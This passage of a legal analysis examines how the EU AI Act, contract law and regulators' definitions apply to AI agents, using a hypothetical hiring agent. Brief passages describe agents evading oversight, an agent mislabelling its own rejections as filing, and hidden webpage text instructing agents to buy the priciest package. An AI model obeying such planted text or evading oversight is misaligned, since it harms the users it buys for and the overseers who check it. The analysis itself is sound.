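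Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this the only relevant factor. Human involvement has "no effect on the classification", because a reviewer does not change what a system is for. A CV-ranking tool therefore stays within Annex III even if the provider requires a person to confirm each ranking.

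Article 22 GDPR does not apply to a decision that a human genuinely reviews. The AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The Act also differs from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons, where the Chair set aside intended purpose and kept only capability. Classification under Annex III depends on intended purpose, so an agent that could rank job applicants, but that its provider sells only for sorting invoices, is not high-risk under that annex.

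The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, whether or not anyone uses it for the listed purpose. This rule is easier to apply to software that does the same job for years than to an agent that regularly receives new goals. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which includes the setting in which people are meant to use it. A user who types "fill a night-shift post by Friday" gives an agent an objective, but the provider's documents still determine the intended purpose.

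### Four exceptions and the limit for profiling

Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system on the Annex III list if it is intended only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
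- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

In all four cases the system should not materially influence the outcome, and the European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders can qualify, but it loses the exemption if it also labels some documents "less useful", because that is a judgement about the evidence. Software that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but software that recommends a result is not. The official's involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but it does not create an exemption by itself.

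Providers assess their own systems. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later disagree and order corrections, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires evaluating the person, so grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistencies could have been exempt, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters. This limit will affect many agents, because an agent that reads about individuals and decides what to do about each one is usually evaluating them.

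### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Most agents run on another company's general-purpose model. The Act regulates the model separately, under rules that have applied since August 2025. The model's provider must supply technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, this class covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and others that the European Commission designates. The Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site, that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation under Article 51 and Annex XIII. The voluntary code of practice for these models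 also calls for providers to consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage risk.

The designation applies to the model, however, not to any particular agent. Hardly any duties may apply to an agent that sorts recipes, even if it uses a powerful model that is subject to systemic-risk duties, and a hiring agent can be high-risk even if it uses a less powerful model.

The boundary between developing a model and building on it also works poorly for agents. Under Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a model provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports criticism that this threshold covers both too much and too little. Giving a model a bank account, a mailbox and permission to act without asking may change what it can do in the world far more than extra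 training would. Doing so uses no training compute, however, so the rules for AI systems have to deal with that change.

### An agent with no fixed purpose

A provider that sells an agent for "any office task" neither names nor excludes the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, if the instructions, terms and marketing present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

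*AI Agents Under EU Law*, written a month before the draft, describes the resulting choice. The provider of an agent platform can exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, both in the contract and technically, or design for the strictest rules it can foresee. Most will probably exclude those uses, because few will want to prepare every general assistant for recruitment, policing and university admissions.

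Under the draft guidelines, all of a provider's materials should set clear, concrete and coherent limits, but the passage on general-purpose systems does not require a technical block. A provider could comply through careful wording while its agent still ranked job applicants for anyone who asked. The final guidelines would be stronger if they treated a provider's knowledge of widespread high-risk use as evidence of its real intention. Tesla's records of inattentive drivers played a similar role in the Benavides case.

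### A deployer who adds tools

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The deployer has lighter duties, but it can take on the provider's. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
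- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Adding a tool is not on this list, so the effect depends on what the tool is for. Suppose the hiring company had bought a general office agent whose provider clearly ruled out recruitment. Connecting it to the staff calendar would not change its purpose, but connecting it to the applicant database and telling it to reject unsuitable people would give it a purpose on the Annex III list. The company would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the documentation, testing and risk management that it had assumed a software vendor would handle.

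It is unclear whether an ordinary instruction can change a system's intended purpose, or whether this takes something more lasting, such as a new configuration. It is also unclear when a change to a system that is already high-risk counts as a substantial modification, since an agent's model, tools and memory may all change in a month. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is also working on guidelines for substantial modification.

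Original providers keep some responsibility whatever the deployer does. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, they must still define and document the intended purpose and assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Companies that supply components to a high-risk system may also have to assist its provider.

### Oversight at an agent's speed

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, though not whether it is classed as high-risk.

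A stop button is of little use if the agent sends all 180 rejections before anyone starts reading the log. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each step. The provider can let the agent read and sort at full speed but hold the rejections until someone has looked at them, which would be better oversight than a live feed that nobody can follow.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes a way to decide which of an agent's steps need a person. The provider would organise the agent's possible actions into four layers: the field of work, the business process, the type of decision and the individual action. Each action would inherit the risks and legal duties of the layers above it. While the agent runs, the software would combine these with current information, such as the model's confidence and the person affected, so the same type of decision could go through automatically on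 one occasion and wait for a human on another.

In the hiring case, every rejection would be labelled high-risk because recruitment is high-risk, and an application with an unfamiliar foreign qualification could go straight to the manager. If the agent labelled its own actions, it could record a rejection as filing, so the checks would have to run in software that the model cannot alter. The same paper recommends that limits on an agent's privileges be set outside the model, and warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, may lead an agent to evade oversight.

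The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This follows from the Act's requirements, because a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed since testing cannot show that the tests still apply. The conclusion would not rule out an agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and complete logs.

### Agents that call other agents

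A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing hiring work among several agents. One could extract facts from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could send the emails. The provider could then claim that each agent performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's draft would prevent this by assessing linked AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The draft expressly applies this to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. The US directive on autonomous weapons leaves a similar question, whether targeting software and its drones are one system, to a dictionary definition.

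The draft is less clear about whether a harmless agent in such a chain is exempt. One paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of a "complex interconnected" set-up, such as an agentic one. Read literally, this would make a calendar tool high-risk as soon as a hiring agent called it. Another paragraph keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the assessment of an individual case. Reading the first paragraph more narrowly makes more sense, because the parts are treated together on account of their combined effect on the decision.

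On that reading, the booking agent in the hiring case stays exempt if it only finds times that suit both sides. It would lose the exemption if it dropped candidates who did not answer within an hour or gave the best slots to those with the highest scores.

The rule on linked systems does not itself determine who the provider of the combination is. Each vendor knows its own product, and perhaps only the hiring company knows that the two work together. The company is therefore the obvious candidate under Article 25, but it may only have entered one vendor's address in the other's settings.

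### The Commission's position and its critics

The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category. It states on its help site that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply to them. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" because the technology is changing quickly. The AI Office may develop further strategies if necessary, and it has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

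*AI Agents Under EU Law* agrees that the definition covers agents and regards the lack of a legal definition of "agent" as a deliberate choice. It criticises the lack of guidance, since by early 2026 the AI Office had published nothing specific on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes during operation. The paper also cites legal scholars who argue that the Act assumes a distinct product, a stable level of risk and fixed roles, assumptions that agents undermine. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, concluded that the technical standards in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A policy committee of ACM Europe, a computing association, raised similar concerns about oversight.

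The Commission is right about the definition, and a special category for agents would add a new boundary dispute without solving the problems with Articles 14 and 25. But as the critics point out, coverage alone leaves providers unsure what to do. The May draft's rules on broadly marketed systems and linked agents address part of this complaint. The draft leaves open who becomes the provider when a customer reconfigures an agent, which may matter most to the companies involved.

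### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set these dates when it amended the Act in 2026. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun in August 2026.

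Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Until then, the draft's examples indicate how the Commission reads the Act, but they may change.

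### The hiring agent and the personal assistant

Suppose the vendor sells its agent for recruitment. The European Commission's draft gives an example close to nearly every task the agent performs. The table shows how the draft would classify each task if a separate program performed only that task.

| Task | Classification |
|---|---|
| Rejecting or shortlisting applicants | High-risk |
| Working out what qualifications a job advert should demand | High-risk if it affects applicants' prospects |
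| Choosing who sees an advert by profiling people | High-risk |
| Placing an advert on a job site that anyone can visit | Outside the list |
| Booking interviews at convenient times | Exempt |

The 180 rejections make the agent high-risk. It evaluates people using their personal data, so no exception applies. The manager's click does not affect the classification, which would be the same even if she read all 200 applications herself. The adverts fell outside all four data protection rules, but they could also make the agent high-risk. If the agent spent the 2,000 euros on showing the vacancy to people it had profiled, that alone would be a high-risk use.

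The vendor is the provider, and must manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment. The hiring company is the deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties begin in December 2027. Article 22 GDPR already applies to the rejections.

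Suppose a private person uses the same software to answer email, book travel and keep a calendar, and the vendor markets it only for those tasks. It is not high-risk, although it runs on the same model and loop and may be more autonomous, for example if its owner lets it spend 2,000 euros on a holiday without asking. If it deals directly with other people, transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 require the vendor to make sure they know it is AI. The owner is not a deployer, because the Act's definition leaves out personal, non-professional use.

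The assistant could even help a job seeker apply for work. Under the Commission's draft, software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker or tailors their CV to an advert falls outside the employment category, because the job seeker controls it rather than the employer.

The position changes if the owner runs a bakery and asks the assistant to choose the best three of forty applicants for a job there. This use is professional and is on the Annex III list. If the vendor had advertised the assistant for any task at home or at work, the assistant would have been high-risk from the start, and the vendor would have the provider's duties. If the vendor had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the baker might have become the provider of a high-risk system by typing one instruction, with duties that a small bakery could hardly perform.

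## Contract law: programs that make agreements without human review

When an agent buys something, whether the deal binds the agent's user matters more than the purpose its provider intended. American lawmakers answered that question for computer programs in 1999, and their definition fits today's agents better than most later definitions do. Their rule establishes that such a deal can be a contract, but it gives little guidance when a program overspends or agrees to an absurd price.

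### The American "electronic agent"

Every American state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has nearly the same definition but specifies that the review must be absent at the time of the action.

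Section 14, the main rule, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* both use this wording. An electronic agent can also contract with a person who freely takes an action, such as clicking a button, knowing it will complete the deal. If the hiring agent orders an advert from a job site's automated checkout, the two companies can have a contract that nobody at either company has seen.

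The definition fits AI agents well because it applies to one act at a time and depends only on whether a person reviewed that act. It isn't limited to a task such as driving or attacking targets, and it applies even if the agent received its goal this morning. If the company lets the agent order adverts without asking, the agent is an electronic agent for those orders. If the manager checks and approves an order, she makes that contract in the ordinary way. In their official comment, the drafters assumed programs that follow preset instructions, but they mentioned future ones with the ability to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

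An electronic agent is not an agent in the common-law sense, which is somebody authorised by another person (the principal) to act for them. A principal whose human agent exceeds that authority is generally bound only if the principal led the other side to believe the agent was authorised, or accepts the deal afterwards. Otherwise, the other side can usually claim against the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this law to AI agents, together with the economic theory of how principals control the people who act for them. The analogy is useful for working out what a company led its sellers to believe, but it fails when the other side needs to claim against the agent, because a program has no money and cannot be sued.

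UETA has no rules of this kind on authority. The official comment treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The statute protects an individual who presses the wrong key while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct the error, but it offers no similar protection to a company whose own program goes wrong. E-SIGN requires that the program's act be legally attributable to the person it would bind, but doesn't define when it is. Ordinary contract law has to fill these gaps.

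### Quoine v. B2C2

The best-known attempt to apply the ordinary law of mistake to programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98 percent of the market-making orders on it, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its quoting program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Six days later, when few orders were left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay Ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

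That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange. Its director Maxime Boonen, who wrote almost all of the program, included a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. The fallback was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange took about 3,092 Bitcoin from the two customers' accounts in return for 309 Ether, which would have cost around 12 Bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

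Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, so it tried to justify the cancellation by arguing that the customers had bought by mistake. As *Algorithmic contracts* explains, a one-sided mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void in Singapore if the other party actually knew of it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules require a state of mind, which neither program had.

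The trial judge therefore examined what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal also focused on the programmer but, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, considered his knowledge up to the moment the contract was formed. It considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to exploit that mistake. Boonen had already lowered the fallback price twice, and the trial judge found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and had not seen a real possibility that anyone would trade at that price.

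Quoine lost the contract claim by four judges to one (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). The court found that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Asia Law Network describes the customers' error as a wrong assumption about how the platform worked. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have considered what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades.

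### When nobody wrote the price

The majority's approach depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen typed the number 10, so a court could sensibly examine why he chose it. With an AI agent, there may be no typed number and no person whose reasons a court could examine.

Suppose a fault on a job site shows a 1,000-euro advert at 1 euro, and a company's hiring agent buys 500. The model's developer, the agent's vendor and the company's manager each contributed to the purchase, but none of them knew the price. If a court looked only at what they knew, the company would keep the adverts. But the agent might have written in its log, just before ordering, that the price was probably an error. A human buyer who had that thought would risk losing the contract.

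*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* links this difficulty to the "black box problem", the difficulty of explaining how such systems reach their results. An agent's log may record more than a trader remembers, but it is more reliable evidence of what the agent had retrieved than of why it acted.

Mance's approach would work better here. A court could consider what a reasonable buyer would have realised from the information the agent had. Traders would lose some certainty, since a court could undo a deal that no person had known to be wrong. That loss is serious on a volatile exchange but much smaller for job adverts, where a price a thousand times too low is plainly an error.

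### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which states can enact with or without changes, and published it with a guide to each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a person, whether or not it is deterministic. Because of the word "necessary", a system can meet the definition even if somebody oversees it. The hiring agent would therefore probably still be an automated system while the manager approved its orders, although her review would take those orders outside UETA's definition.

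The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because these words might imply that a machine has a will of its own. Their guide describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality.

Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 covers attribution, which means treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, and if they have not, the act is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the adverts, all of these point to the hiring company, even if the vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The company cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected, but it keeps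 any claim it has against the vendor.

Only Article 8, which states may leave out, gives users relief when a program acts unexpectedly. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, such actions can result from programming errors, outside interference, or a system working as designed.

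Article 8 might not have protected Quoine. Few customers would expect to pay 250 times the market rate, but a court would still have to decide whether B2C2 should have known this when no person was watching. The parties' agreement, including a platform's rules, also overrides the article, and B2C2 could have pointed to the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

The drafters considered a separate rule that would have used a system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation to establish what the user knew or intended. They left the question to judges because national rules and situations vary widely. A court applying the law of mistake to an AI agent would therefore face the same difficulty as before, even in a state that had enacted the whole Model Law.

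No state appears to have enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting yet. An overview by UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, lists which states have enacted its model laws and has no column for this one, though a state may have passed similar rules without reporting them. By comparison, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

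The newer law may spread as part of broader legal texts. An article in the Cambridge International Law Journal describes the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which includes automated contracting. According to Slaw, the Model Law aims partly to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent texts. UNCITRAL's secretariat is also preparing to consolidate its texts on electronic commerce, according to a May note (UNCITRAL, 2026).

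### European law on declarations made by software

In many European countries, a contract consists of matching declarations of will, so lawyers have to explain whose will a program's message expresses. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the declaration comes from the company that uses the computer, and that its meaning depends on how a human reader could fairly understand it, not on how the computer would process it.

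German law is also more lenient than Singapore's about accidental errors. In 2005 the same court allowed a seller to cancel the sale of a laptop after software had changed the intended price of 2,650 euros to 245. A seller can cancel even if the buyer didn't know about the error, but normally has to compensate a buyer who relied on the deal in good faith. This rule helps less when an agent weighs several offers and picks a poor one, because that error resembles bad judgement more than a typing mistake, and bad judgement generally gives no right to cancel.

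Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar, has proposed giving software agents limited legal capacity, so that the rules on representatives who exceed their authority would apply to them. An agent's authority would then matter directly in law, but a seller left without a contract would still gain nothing by suing the agent. Hacker and Holweg instead propose a "traffic light" system, in which the permission an agent needs depends on the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

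The statutory list would be more useful than the traffic lights to people who deal with agents, because anyone can read a statute, but a seller can't see which tasks a customer has marked green or red. Unless the law also required agents to disclose their limits, the traffic lights would mainly govern relations between the company and its vendor.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, published rules in 2025 on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules start from the principle that an assistant's acts count as the consumer's, and that the consumer keeps the protection of ordinary consumer law. Under the rules, consumers should also be able to set the assistant's limits. The rules are not binding, and the hiring company could not use them because it is not a consumer, but they would suit the personal assistant that books its owner's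 holiday. Existing EU law lets consumers withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for particular dates, so limits set in advance matter most for such bookings.

### The hiring agent buys adverts

If the company told the agent to spend no more than 2,000 euros on adverts, and the agent spends exactly that without asking anyone, the company has to pay, even though the manager would have chosen other job sites. UETA and the Model Law both lead to this result, and ordinary European contract law would too. The company may also be bound by terms it has never seen, such as a clause that renews an advert every month, unless a rule on unfair or surprising terms protects it.

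Suppose the agent orders adverts for 5,000 euros. The limit was a private instruction, and the job site saw only a normal order from a customer with a valid account. Under the Model Law, the order still counts as the company's. Article 8 would probably not help the company, because the job site had no reason to suspect anything. The company might also struggle to show that it could not have expected the overspending, since agents can lose early instructions. The result would probably be the same under agency law if the company had set up the account and left the agent to use it, because that would look like permission to order.

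The result changes if the seller knows the limit. If each order carried a readable statement that the agent could spend only 2,000 euros in total with that seller, the seller could hardly rely on an order that took the total over that limit. The seller might also have reason to doubt an order that is strange in itself, such as 300 copies of the same advert within a minute.

A company that wants certainty should set the limit in the ordering tool, where the model cannot change it. A spending cap on the company's card is less effective, because the card issuer may decline the payment after the order has created a debt.

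A buyer can usually cancel a contract, and often claim compensation, if a false statement of fact led them into it. Suppose an agent chooses a job site because it advertises 50,000 registered night workers, when it has only 500. The job site might argue that the statement misled nobody, since no person at the buyer's company read it.

A court should reject that argument. If the law treats the agent's order as the company's act, it should also treat the company as having relied on what the agent read. Otherwise sellers could lie to software without liability. The company would still need evidence of reliance, such as a log showing that the agent had opened the page and compared the sites by number of users. Rerunning the agent with the true figure would also help show whether the false one affected its choice.

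The page might instead contain hidden text instructing any agent to buy the most expensive package. An instruction is not a false statement of fact, so the rules on misrepresentation don't fit it well. Article 8 fits much better if the seller wrote the text, because the seller would know that the company did not expect the purchase. If a stranger planted the text on an honest seller's page, the seller would not know this, and the company would probably have to pay unless the seller should have noticed.

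## Definitions and autonomy levels written for AI agents

The American definition of an electronic agent dates from 1999, and lawmakers have written little since about AI agents specifically. Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that by March 2026 no major treaty, statute or regulation contained a generally used binding definition of "agentic AI". Regulators have instead published descriptions that have no legal force but give some idea of how they will apply the laws they enforce. Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, much like the SAE levels for cars.

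### How regulators describe agents

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). It describes an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals, and agentic AI as a system that coordinates several agents to achieve larger ones. Its example of agentic AI is a medical system in which one agent reads scans, another fetches patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth directs the others. In November 2025 the EDPS thought that most practical applications were single agents under significant human oversight, and therefore not agentic AI. Teams of agents have become much more common since then.

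Under this distinction, the hiring agent counts as an AI agent, not agentic AI, while it rejects 180 people. It could count as agentic AI only when it uses another vendor's agent to book interviews, which is probably its least harmful task.

The ICO, a British regulator, defines "agentic AI" by its tools rather than by the number of agents. The term covers a large language model, or a similar model, that developers have integrated with tools such as databases, memory or an operating system. How agentic the model is can vary significantly with those tools. The ICO's report excludes chatbots without external tools, even if their vendors sell them as agents. One of its examples is recruitment, where early agents write a job description, filter applicants, hold a first interview by chat and book the next one.

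Other descriptions are looser. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a joint forum of British regulators, describes layers: the agents, the outside environment where their actions take effect and, where appropriate, an interface through which people set goals and supervise. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, has the shortest definition, an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". It doesn't mention tools or steps, so it could cover a chatbot that writes a poem.

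The ICO's approach is the most useful of these for lawyers because a court can check which tools a program had. But none of the descriptions triggers a duty. The hiring company still has to ask whether a person took part in each rejection, and knowing whether its software counts as agentic doesn't help it answer that.

### A survey of eleven definitions

Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts with the technical documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. The EU AI Act is the only binding law among the texts. The others are the OECD and G7 principles, the 2023 risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, publications from the EDPS, the ICO, the European Commission, New Zealand and New South Wales, an academic working paper, and a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

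The sample contains no American state statutes and no Chinese or South Korean laws, so it does not rule out that a legislature in one of those places has defined an AI agent. For Singapore, it includes the 2020 edition of the general AI governance framework but not the separate 2026 framework for agentic AI.

The survey finds four recurring errors:

- **Anthropomorphism.** Texts credit software with human faculties. New South Wales, for example, describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act".
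- **Confusing an agent with a team.** The EDPS and a European Commission report reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents.
- **Treating autonomy as a scale.** The AI Act and NIST refer to "varying levels of autonomy", although an agent differs from a chatbot in its structure.
- **Mistaking stored text for learning.** New South Wales and the Bank of Singapore describe agents that learn as they work, although the model inside usually stays fixed and the program only feeds saved text back into it.

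Osmond and Jego blame the exclusion of engineers from drafting, a vocabulary borrowed from human thought, and concepts from a time when an AI system turned one input into one output. They want rules to target what engineers control, such as tool permissions, the agent's isolation from other systems, and the orchestration code.

The criticism of the team-based definitions is the strongest, because a single agent that can change a live database may do far more damage than several models that only exchange messages.

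The charge of anthropomorphism is less fair to the ICO, which takes no position on whether language models reason. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* adds that agentic systems will not be conscious, despite the language of agency. One of the ICO's key findings is that the design and architecture of an agentic system affect how data protection law applies, which is close to what the survey argues regulators should recognise. The survey also credits the ICO with conceding that there is "no legal definition of agentic AI", but it takes those words from a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

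Osmond and Jego also expect too much of access controls. They argue that an agent can find new uses for personal data only if its developer failed to restrict its access. But the hiring agent has to read CVs to do its job, and no permission setting stops it from treating a postcode or a career break as a reason to reject somebody. Osmond and Jego also describe an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded" by its system prompt (its standing instructions), among other things. Yet when the working paper proposes that agents check their own actions against a treaty, the two dismiss the idea as advanced prompt engineering. The second position is right, since a model can fail to follow an instruction.

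They correctly describe how memory works, but their legal conclusion doesn't follow. They warn that regulators might demand a fresh assessment when "the system has not changed at all". But if the hiring agent saves a note that the manager prefers local candidates, it may reject different people next week even though the model is the same. It makes no difference to a rejected applicant whether the change happened in the model or in a text file.

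The paper's own definition describes an autonomous system that pursues goals by perceiving context, planning and carrying out steps through tools and other agents, with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". It uses the word "autonomous" to define autonomy, keeps some of the human vocabulary the paper objects to, and depends on the word "minimal", which is a matter of degree. It also requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this would exclude an agent that ignored its guardrails, which is the case a regulator would most want to cover.

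### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

According to Osmond and Jego, autonomy in computer science arises when a program runs the model in a loop, with each result feeding the next step, instead of calling it once, so it is not a "level" or a sliding scale. They are right that the loop is either present or absent, and having fewer people watch a chatbot without tools does not make it an agent.

Definitions of AI agents also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. If a hiring agent has ten tools, the company can require approval for all, some or none of them without changing the agent's loop. An agent that must ask before every email has the same structure as one that never asks, but a rejected applicant's legal position under Article 22 GDPR would be very different in the two cases.

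Definitions also differ within computer science. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy "to the extent that" it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. Autonomy in this definition is also a matter of degree, but it means independence from the designer rather than from a supervisor.

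A program either is or isn't an agent, depending on its structure, but its level of autonomy depends on how much it may do without a person. The AI Act's definition covers both chatbots and agents, so its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" can only describe how autonomous a system is, not whether it is an agent.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by what its user does. Its running example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, given to the same model with the same tools at five settings.

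| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Nothing happens without a request or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and approves important actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set |
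| 5 | Observer | Reads the log | An emergency off switch |

The "user" can be another AI agent. If one agent hires another to make a booking, for instance, the first is the user and could be the approver. A law that required human oversight would have to explicitly exclude approval by an AI agent.

Under the scheme, which has no direct legal effect, an outside body such as a government agency or a non-profit would issue a certificate stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run private tests. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

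To measure the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with nobody helping. If it passes a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, the user becomes a little more involved in each round until the agent succeeds, and the user's log determines the level.

This test partly measures capability, which the scheme separates from autonomy. An agent that performs poorly but never asks permission would fail the unassisted round and could get a low level, although in practice nobody supervises it. Checking its permission settings would take less work and come closer to the scheme's definition of autonomy. The test would still be useful for finding out whether an agent asks for help when it should.

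### Four dimensions instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the vehicle levels for autonomy and adds three scales, each running from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and where it acts. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. Generality rises from one task to every kind of human intellectual work.

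They grade four systems, including a Waymo driverless car, which gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but 2 for generality because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other three properties when it has tools. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy because its actions affect only the game.

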